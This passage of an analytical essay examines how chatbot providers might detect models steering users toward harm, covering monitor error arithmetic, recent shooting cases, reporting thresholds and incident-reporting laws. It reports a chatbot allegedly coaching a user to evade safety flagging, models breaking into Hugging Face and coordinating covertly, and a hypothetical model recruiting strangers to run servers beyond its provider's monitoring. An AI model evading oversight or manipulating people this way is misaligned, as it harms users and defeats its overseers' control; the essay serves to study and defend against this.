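Tamkin and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They had Claude score how concerning 500,000 conversations were, then compared the scores with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers, group by group. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had flagged too many résumés, questions about computer security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They had also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A provider could look for missed steering in the same way, but it would find only the cases that the scoring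 model could recognise.

### Adding a second check

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to run a more careful check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second check has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. It would keep about 74 of the 83 real cases and 1,000 of the million false alarms.

About one flag in 14 is now a real case. At five minutes each, a day's flags would take about 90 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 11 or 12 people. But the system now misses 26 of the 100 cases instead of 17.

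These results depend heavily on the assumed base rate. The table shows what happens at other rates, still with 100 million conversations a day.

| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged by both checks | False alarms from both checks | Real share after one check | Real share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 74,430 | 999 | 7.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,443 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 88% |
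| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 744 | 1,000 | 0.08% | 43% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 74 | 1,000 | 0.008% | 6.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.0008% | 0.7% |

Nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. The rows differ mainly in how many real cases they contain.

Severe reality distortion occurs at a rate of roughly one in a thousand, which puts it near the top of the table. If two checks worked this well on it, nearly every flag would be real, and the provider would have to decide how to respond to tens of thousands of people a day. Covert instructions are probably much rarer, so most flags from the same two checks would be false alarms. A provider could therefore have good reason to monitor for mutual reinforcement even if it decided that searching for covert instructions wasn't worth the effort.

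The table also assumes that the first check catches 82.7% of every kind of steering. If it caught only 37.1% of covert instructions, which was the guard's recall on "scheming" replies, the two checks together would find 33 of the 100 cases in the one-in-a-million row and still raise the same 1,000 false alarms.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

Cutting a million false alarms to 1,000 is realistic only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless conversation. That seems unlikely. If a landlord's question about disabling a smoke detector looks suspicious to one model, it will probably look suspicious to another.

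If the second check read all 100 million conversations, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of them, or 100,000. In the worst case, all of those would be among the million that the first check flagged, and 100,000 false alarms would remain after both checks instead of 1,000.

The number of real cases caught would change much less. The first check catches 83 of the 100, and the second would catch 90 if it were run on all of them, so the number caught by both must be between 73 and 83. Shared mistakes therefore have little effect on how much steering the system catches, but they could make false alarms a hundred times more numerous. In the worst case, only about one flag in 1,200 would be real.

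Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores. They had hoped the guards would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, which would raise the highest score. But the scores were so closely correlated that the five guards behaved much like one, and average recall fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

A provider can test the second check on a sample of the first check's false alarms instead of assuming that the two checks' errors are independent. If the second check wrongly flags 2% of that sample, the provider should expect about 20,000 false alarms a day, whatever the second check's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

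Checks are also less likely to share mistakes if they look for different things. One could look for the kind of act the assistant recommends, and the other for signs of deception or pressure. Suppose a filter keeps only conversations in which the assistant tells someone to switch off or block a safety device. If it reduces the 100 million conversations to 100,000 and keeps 50 of the 100 real cases, the base rate rises from one in a million to one in 2,000. A monitor with 82.7% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then find 41 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. This takes about as much of reviewers' time as the original pair of checks and finds fewer cases, but its first filter is easier to define and test. The 1% rate would still need testing on conversations about safety devices, which may set off more false alarms than ordinary ones.

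### Counting accounts instead of conversations

Gavalas talked to Gemini for seven weeks, so a monitor would have had many chances to detect a problem. A provider could therefore wait until an account has collected several flags before acting.

For simplicity, suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the provider reviewed every account with at least one flag, it would review nearly 10% of harmless accounts, or almost a million. If it reviewed only accounts with three or more flags, chance alone would produce about 1,100 false alarms.

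Because this rule groups conversations by account, even a weak monitor can be fairly good at detecting a user whom a model steers in all ten conversations. A monitor that catches only 37.1% of harmful conversations would flag at least three of the ten 78% of the time.

The same rule cuts the chance that the provider reviews the clerk's account from about 83% to 0.3%. She has one harmful conversation and nine ordinary ones. A monitor with 82.7% recall would probably flag the harmful one, but her account would reach three flags only if at least two ordinary conversations also set off false alarms.

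Harmless flags also tend to cluster on the same accounts. For example, a locksmith may ask about locks every week, and a Dungeons & Dragons player may keep posting combat statistics. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 30% of conversations from one user in a hundred and 0.7% from everyone else, which averages about 1%. The three-flag rule would then pick out about 62,000 harmless accounts instead of 1,100, nearly all belonging to people with unusual jobs or hobbies. The provider could compare each account with its own history, so that a question about locks counted for less from a locksmith than from someone who had never asked about them. But that would also make it easier for a model to steer the locksmith without being flagged.

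Counting by account would also miss a model that gives many people one instruction each. To catch that, the provider would have to group the assistant's instructions across accounts, and a tool like Clio could help with this after all. At the estimated 2024 prices, grouping a million flagged conversations would cost less than $500, and staff could dismiss whole groups of résumés and game statistics at once. They would need to be more careful with a group about testing burglar alarms. Most of those conversations would come from people who really were testing an alarm, but dismissing the whole group would also dismiss the clerk's conversation.

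## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

Once a reviewer agrees that a flagged conversation looks dangerous, the provider has to choose a response, such as banning the user or calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI faced this choice over a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its software had flagged her chats and its staff had read them, but the company did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

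### Tumbler Ridge

The teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had used ChatGPT to describe scenarios involving gun violence. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police, and the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account for misuse and took no further action.

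The two sides disagree about how OpenAI reached that decision. Survivors and victims' families allege that its investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty complaints, filed in September 2026, which also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. The complaints name the team's head, Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part.

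The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI said she had somehow evaded its systems for stopping banned users from returning, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company found the second account only after the police named her. On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

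Later that month OpenAI announced that it had changed its criteria and would have reported her case to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time.

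OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that the risk was not imminent, since the attack was eight months away. If so, the fault lay in the threshold, which required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The company's April statement still uses both words, so the change seems to be mainly in what evidence reviewers may accept, rather than in what they have to conclude from it. It is also easy to write criteria that would have caught one known attacker, so a better measure of the new criteria would be how many other users OpenAI would have reported to the police under them. The statement doesn't give that number.

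British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." OpenAI replied that it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

The province's claim is plausible but hard to prove. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, and she had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation. Police would have learned from a call what she was writing to ChatGPT. They might then have looked for guns, or they might have added the information to their files without acting on it.

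In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), it told the court that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that, from November 2025, average use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three. If those figures are right, a monitor that watched for growing use would have rated the account as less risky as the attack approached.

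### The chatbot's part

A complaint on behalf of a 12-year-old survivor, quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), also alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them. OpenAI responded that it has zero tolerance for the use of its tools in violence and has improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

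According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), the chatbot also advised Van Rootselaar on how to keep OpenAI's systems from flagging her again. Such advice makes monitoring of user messages least reliable for the users who are most important to catch, because they learn to leave out the signs that would get them flagged. A ban doesn't help with this, since the user can use the advice on a new account and the model can give it to others.

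But the advice appears in the model's replies, where a provider can look for it. A monitor can detect that the model is explaining how to get around the provider's checks without working out what the user intends. Novelists and security researchers, for example, would set off some false alarms, but probably far fewer than with a search for violent language. If a model were steering people for an aim of its own, how to get around these checks might also be one of the first things it taught them.

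Nothing public suggests that ChatGPT had such an aim here. Van Rootselaar apparently brought up violence herself, so the case looks like misuse, perhaps with the user and the model reinforcing each other, as in other logs. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT affirmed to her that she was sadistic and fixated on death.

She may also have had human encouragement. In October the FBI arrested a person in Washington state who had allegedly given her advice and money in the six months before the attack, mostly through daily messages on the chat platform Discord. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, even a careful reviewer at OpenAI could have seen only one of her two sources of encouragement.

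On 3 December 2026, a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. She allowed limited redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, and called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue in these cases", according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs are due to be released on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Outsiders could then read both sides of the conversation and check who first proposed what.

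British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too, and the inquiry covers the potential for ChatGPT's responses "to influence behaviour". OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### A threat in a "diary"

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and passed them to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

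Court records list a felony charge, dated 30 September, for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The sheriff said the woman used AI like a "diary", and RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* says she reportedly denied any real intention to attack. The court set her arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

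It isn't clear that the Florida messages were more alarming than those from Tumbler Ridge. Global News, citing Mother Jones, reports that Van Rootselaar had also discussed attacking a real place, a famous mall, before OpenAI banned her first account. OpenAI and Anthropic may have applied different thresholds, but press accounts of Anthropic's review leave out how many people took part, how sure they were, and whether they considered a milder response. There is no sign that Claude encouraged the woman, but the accounts quote only her messages, so readers couldn't tell if it had.

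Her defence may depend on whether her chats with Claude count as a private diary. The Florida law covers threats made in such a way that another person may view them, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. A defence lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, not threatening anyone. A prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's staff may read chats to enforce its rules. If a court agreed with the prosecutor, a private remark would have become a crime partly because the provider monitors chats.

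Other referrals have ended differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes a Claude user in San Francisco who threatened Anthropic's chief executive in August and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who neither arrested nor charged him. OpenAI reported another Florida user to the FBI after he wrote about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

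### How sure must a provider be?

Many people voice violent thoughts that they will never act on, and some may find it safer to tell a chatbot than a friend. They can lose a job or their freedom after a police visit, and the prospect of one may stop others from confiding at all. A chat also gives only a partial picture of a person, and specialists in threat assessment, who try to judge whether someone will turn violent, would want to know how the person behaves elsewhere.

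Some rough arithmetic shows why this objection doesn't settle the matter. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, q the chance that a police report would prevent the attack, H the harm the attack would do, and C the harm that a report does to someone who would never have acted. Reporting does more good than harm if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report would prevent half of all attacks. Reporting is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the flagged user is an attacker, is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. At that threshold the provider would report 500 harmless people for every attacker. The policy could be justified even though the objection would be right about nearly everyone reported.

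The answer depends heavily on what the police can do. If a report would prevent only 5% of attacks, perhaps because the police already know the person and have no grounds to act, p has to exceed 1 in 51, or about 2%. But a visit from a mental health team would probably do less harm than a felony charge, so a provider could justify requesting one on weaker evidence.

These figures are illustrative, and no reviewer can tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk by reading a transcript. The formula also treats p as something the provider can only estimate, but when the provider's own model is pushing the user toward the act, the provider may be able to lower p by stopping the model.

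### Responses when the model did the steering

A ban would at least cut the user off from the model. It might have separated Jonathan Gavalas from the persona that allegedly sent him to the storage center, if he didn't open a second account. But other users would still have access to the same model, and Google could no longer have monitored a man in danger. A sudden ban could also make things worse for someone attached to a persona, such as the man in Moore and colleagues' logs who wanted revenge for his lost AI girlfriend.

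Banning the caretaker of the apartment building would be useless, because he would lose his chatbot but the back door would still be chained.

Warnings usually tell users that they may have broken a rule, which would only confuse the caretaker. He needs to be told that the chatbot's advice about the door, the alarm, the boiler and the paint thinner was dangerous, and how to undo anything he did because of it. Car makers send owners similar notices about faulty brakes. OpenAI's April statement doesn't mention such a notice. The notice would work best by email or phone, because a model that had caused the problem could explain away a warning in its own chat.

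A notice like this might also have helped Gavalas, who was allegedly waiting for a truck that did not exist. But Gemini had allegedly told him that federal agents were watching his house, so he might have taken a message from Google as part of the plot. A notice is more likely to help the warehouse clerk, because her only false belief is about the alarm test, and a single phone call could correct it.

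Interrupting the conversation acts on the model rather than the user, and it is the only response fast enough for some cases. In the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, less than three minutes passed between ChatGPT's last answer to the accused man and the first shooting, according to a Tallahassee television station's analysis of his chats, quoted in Mother Jones. No human reviewer could have read the chat, consulted colleagues and reached the police in that time, but a filter on the model's replies could have withheld the answer.

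An interruption also has to last. Google says Gemini gave Gavalas hotline referrals, but his family alleges that it kept encouraging him to die despite them. If both are true, Google would have needed to end the persona permanently.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced plans for a *trusted contact* feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified when the user may need support. A relative or friend could check the chatbot's claims against the real world, which neither the model nor a distant reviewer can easily do. This might be especially valuable when the model has isolated the user, as Gemini allegedly did with Gavalas.

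The user has to have chosen a contact beforehand, though, and that contact may be part of the delusion. ChatGPT allegedly told Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother in Connecticut, that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If she had been his trusted contact, a notification might have let her get help, or it might have confirmed his suspicions. Neither the clerk nor the caretaker is in distress, so nothing in their chats would trigger a notification.

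If an attack is close, a police report may be the only way to protect others. An armed man on his way to an airport is dangerous even if a chatbot sent him. But police and prosecutors deal with people who commit crimes, so a manipulated user may end up as the only suspect. According to court documents, a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking. Convicting him was right if he chose to threaten the women, but it did nothing about the chatbot.

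The Tumbler Ridge investigation likewise focused on a person. In March 2026 the RCMP said that OpenAI was not under investigation, according to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Authorities sometimes investigate the company too. Florida's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the university shooting and later sued it.

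A provider could reduce the risk of blaming the wrong party by sending the police the whole conversation, including the model's replies and any hidden instructions. But the replies might become evidence against the provider, which gives it a reason to withhold them. The user's lawyer and a court deciding how much of the plan was the user's own would need the same material.

Only retraining or withdrawing the model protects its other users. These are also the slowest responses, so they would come too late for the person in the flagged conversation. Withdrawing the model is quicker, but it takes the model away from millions of people who use it safely. A provider might withdraw a model that was telling people to ambush trucks, but probably not one that had given four pieces of bad advice about a boiler room.

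Retraining can also fail if the model has an aim of its own, because penalising only the instructions that reviewers noticed might teach it to give ones they would miss. The provider would therefore need to keep a copy of the exact version and find out why the model gave the instructions before changing anything. It should also warn other users who received similar instructions, since some may still be about to act on them.

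### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

American law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, even when they know about it. Therapists are an exception. In 1976, the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to take reasonable care to protect someone the patient threatens. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

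In October 2026 the husband of a Tumbler Ridge victim invoked this duty against OpenAI. The company answered in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the court should not hold it to a therapist's standard. OpenAI's point that none of the messages mentioned the school is also relevant here, because a therapist's liability depends on an identifiable victim.

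OpenAI's position is closer to a therapist's in some respects than its answer suggests. People confide in ChatGPT, sometimes for months, and OpenAI trains it to respond to distress. The company also has staff who judge whether users are dangerous, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. A therapist's duty rests partly on knowing that a patient may be dangerous and being able to act on it. By June 2025 OpenAI knew enough about Van Rootselaar to ban her.

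But a therapist has met the patient, can ask questions, and is trained to judge the answers, whereas a provider's reviewer has a transcript from an account that may be under a false name, and may have many others to review that day. In the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

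A duty that began only when a reviewer had read a conversation could also encourage providers to read fewer of them. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring a reasonable level of monitoring, though this would further reduce privacy.

Both sides of this debate assume that the danger comes from the patient or the user. A therapist who persuaded a patient to attack someone would face much worse than a claim for failing to warn. When a model has steered a user toward harm, the provider looks more like a manufacturer that has discovered a dangerous fault in its product than a therapist with a dangerous patient. A manufacturer's duty is mainly to warn the people who use the product. In the clerk's case, that would mean calling her before anyone called the police about her.

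OpenAI also rejects this comparison. It told the court that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a tangible product, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Google makes a similar argument against the Gavalas family. A federal court has refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the suit over Soelberg's killing of his mother, which includes a claim for failure to warn. OpenAI had pointed to a related state court case, so the refusal is probably weak evidence of whether the claim will succeed.

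### Proposals in Canada and the United States

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned of regulation if the company did not change its practices. OpenAI promised stricter safety measures and created a direct contact channel with the police, Turki reported for the German broadcaster DW. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urge the Canadian government to include consumer chatbots in a revised version of the proposed act. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI employee, has called for mandatory reporting, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026).

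British Columbia's previous government had also pressed Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to deal with AI. After that government lost an election, its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming premier in November to confirm that he would continue both this effort and the lawsuit (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026). The suit was still active in early December, when the judge noted that the province opposed keeping the chat logs secret.

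On 3 December 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors in the United States wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. They also asked the companies to publish their firearm safety policies and keep auditing them. These requests, described in ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), are not legally binding. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users plan to harm others. OpenAI says it does alert the police when a risk is imminent and credible, but it makes that judgment itself.

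In their letters, the prosecutors address the model's conduct as well as reporting. They warn that chatbots can validate a user's harmful impulses by mirroring them, and they ask companies to stop chatbots from giving information that could facilitate gun violence. They also propose a "crisis protocol" that a user could not undo by changing the subject or calling the conversation role-play. Such a protocol might have ended Gemini's persona in the Gavalas case.

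The protocol would start when someone shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent. Gavalas might have met that condition in September 2025, when Gemini allegedly pushed him to buy guns. The clerk and the caretaker would never meet it, because neither mentions a gun or wants to hurt anyone.

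## Would public reports and outside checks reveal a model acting through people?

A provider that discovers its model steering users could fix the model and tell nobody. Other providers would then not know what to look for, and the users might never learn what they had taken part in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do publish *threat-intelligence reports*, which describe serious abuse they have investigated and stopped. So far these reports have been about people misusing models.

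### From a lead to a published report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one such investigation. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user was producing articles and social media posts about African politics.

In the operation OpenAI called "No Bell", investigators looked at how the user behaved. They found that the user wrote prompts mainly in English, with occasional Russian instructions that the user attributed to a manager. The user asked for text without em-dashes and in the style of a human journalist, probably to hide that a model had written it. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

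The investigators then looked for evidence outside ChatGPT. Some of the text had appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets, a few of which had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operation probably bought it from someone else. Real African news sites had published the longer articles, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

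OpenAI banned the account and published a report on the case, and Meta banned the Pages. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the low end of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 because real news sites had carried the articles.

The No Bell case involved a single ChatGPT account, but investigators often have to link several. In another case from the same report, users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay all defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI found that different ChatGPT accounts had written comments that appeared under the same post.

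### Who is behind the published cases?

Five of OpenAI's 2026 reports describe 12 operations, all run by people. The February report covers seven: four influence operations, two scams, and a group of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails to American officials in the manner of a foreign intelligence service. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam ring in Cambodia, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community". *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers an attempt to extract the models' hidden reasoning, which could help someone copy their abilities. The latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation.

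Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more kinds of harm. Its cases, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involve cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and copying of the model. Those responsible include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware companies and propaganda institutions.

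Google's reports concentrate on cyberattacks and use evidence beyond chats. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google can therefore start from the damage and trace it back to the AI without first finding a suspicious chat.

Attackers are leaving more of the work to models. In most of the cyberattacks that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November, it had found a system that analysed and exploited software flaws without human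 involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. But even when a model runs an attack by itself, it may be doing so for a person who wanted the attack.

OpenAI has reported that its own models started an attack, though on a page separate from its threat reports. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Those models attacked computers during an internal test, and no provider seems to have published a case in which a model directed a person toward a harmful act for an aim of its own.

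### Which methods would still work?

Human operators reveal themselves partly because they have to tell a model what they want. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", workers asking ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI names the scammers' inputs as its main source of evidence about the scam's impact. The clerk who switched off the warehouse alarm had no harmful purpose to reveal, so she would give an investigator no such evidence.

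OpenAI's October report contains the closest human parallel to her situation. A Russian operation set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports for its website. They seem not to have known who they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators mentioned the think tank in internal reports they had written with ChatGPT.

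Nobody could have expected the employees to report the operation. OpenAI found it because their hidden employer kept records on a service that OpenAI could read. A model directing people might leave similar records in its reasoning or memory files, but it may have less reason to, since it has no boss expecting progress reports. Such records can also be misleading. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, and CNA reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. Investigators would also need to check a model's written reasoning against outside evidence.

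Leads from other companies would be harder to get. Meta could help with No Bell because the results appeared on Facebook, and the investigation of the Cambodian scam ring started with a lead from WhatsApp. An alarm company might notice that the warehouse alarm was off at nine on Thursday, but it would have no reason to contact a chatbot provider. Google's approach looks more promising, because a firm investigating the burglary would interview the clerk, and she could show them the chat.

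Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The last two would work for steering with little change, since Anthropic could improve its classifiers and warn other companies whatever the source of the harm. "Disrupt" means banning accounts, which would cut off the clerk. "Attribute" means working out who is behind the activity, and for steering, investigators would need to find out which version of the model wrote the replies, what hidden instructions it had, and whether someone had tampered with it.

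Investigators could blame a model for harm that attackers caused by tampering. Hindustan Times describes suspected North Korean attackers who altered a settings file so that starting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also downloaded their malicious software.

### Three errands

Suppose three people in one city, who have never met, use the same chatbot in the same week. A student asks how to earn extra money. The chatbot suggests that she rent a cheap lock-up with a power supply at 14 Tanner's Yard and sublet it to a computing charity. An office technician asks how to get rid of six old servers. The chatbot tells him that the same charity takes used equipment and he can leave the servers at Tanner's Yard without filling in his company's disposal form. A retired electrician wants to volunteer. The chatbot sends her to Tanner's Yard on Saturday to plug in the servers, connect them to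 a mobile router and lock the door.

The charity doesn't exist. By Saturday night, six servers that still belong to the technician's employer are running in a lock-up, and none of the three people knows what the servers are for. A model could use them to run software where its provider wouldn't see it.

Each conversation looks fine when read separately. The technician's is the most suspicious because he skips a form, but many people do that. The chatbot's replies connect the three conversations, because they mention the same lock-up and charity to all three users, none of whom had mentioned either. An investigator who looked for links between the accounts would find no shared address, payment card or employer.

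Someone therefore has to search by what the model wrote. Software could extract every instruction to go somewhere or do something, along with the places, times and organisations involved, then look for unusual details that recur among unconnected users. Clio would need some changes, because its summaries would leave out the address and it would probably sort the three errands under side jobs, recycling and volunteering. Clio would do much better if the chatbot gave everyone the same odd task, such as photographing the locks on a particular office building.

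Searching for shared addresses would also turn up many coincidences. Suppose the chatbot sends people to a million addresses a day, chosen at random from 10 million. Each address then comes up 0.1 times a day on average and has about a 0.00015 chance of coming up at least three times. Across 10 million addresses, that gives about 1,500 coincidences a day. The real number could be much higher, because chatbots send many people to the same popular restaurants and passport offices.

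An investigator could remove most of these coincidences with a second test, keeping only addresses linked to an organisation that has no trace outside the chats. OpenAI made a similar check when it looked for Dr Godsin in a library catalogue. If one coincidence in a thousand passed, the investigator would have one or two a day to check by hand.

Even then, the model might have no hidden aim. Chatbots sometimes make up organisations, and copies of one model may make up the same one for different users. The company running the app might also have told the chatbot to promote a project that has no website yet. The best evidence against these explanations is how well the errands fit together. An invented charity could explain the advice about recycling, but it is much harder to explain why the chatbot also arranged a room with electricity and someone to connect the router.

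Separate conversations could be coordinated like this even though a chatbot normally can't pass messages from one user to another. Copies with the same aim might independently choose the same cheap lock-up from a public listing, and copies with access to tools might find a way to communicate. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models in that case coordinated by turning an internal software system into a message board.

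### Would the law require a report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as incidents:

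- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

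A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The clerk's case would almost certainly fall outside this definition, because nobody is hurt, the burglary costs far less than $1 billion, and the model deceives her instead of its developer.

If the caretaker's building burned down and 40 residents died, the fire would still be too small to count as a catastrophe. It could count as a loss of control, but the law doesn't define that term. The provider could say that it never lost control, because the chatbot was running normally on the company's computers and the company could have switched it off at any moment. A regulator could answer that a model using people to start a fire is already out of control. That argument would be much stronger if the model had an aim than if it had merely given bad advice, so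 the duty to report could depend on whether the model had an aim, which is the hardest question to settle.

The lock-up case might be the most likely of the three to qualify, although nobody is hurt. The fourth category could apply if the model used the errands to set up a copy of itself beyond its developer's monitoring and hid this from the developer. The developer would still have to accept that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

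New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so a steered user would face much the same obstacles. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 was a better fit in one way, because it listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident, although only where this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That phrase describes the clerk's case quite well, since she never asked the chatbot to switch off an alarm.

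Under both laws, a company can report only what it has noticed. California also requires a way for the public to report incidents, which could help if the clerk's employer traced the burglary to her chat. But the state keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so other providers might learn that an incident had happened without learning what to search for.

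### Courts and regulators

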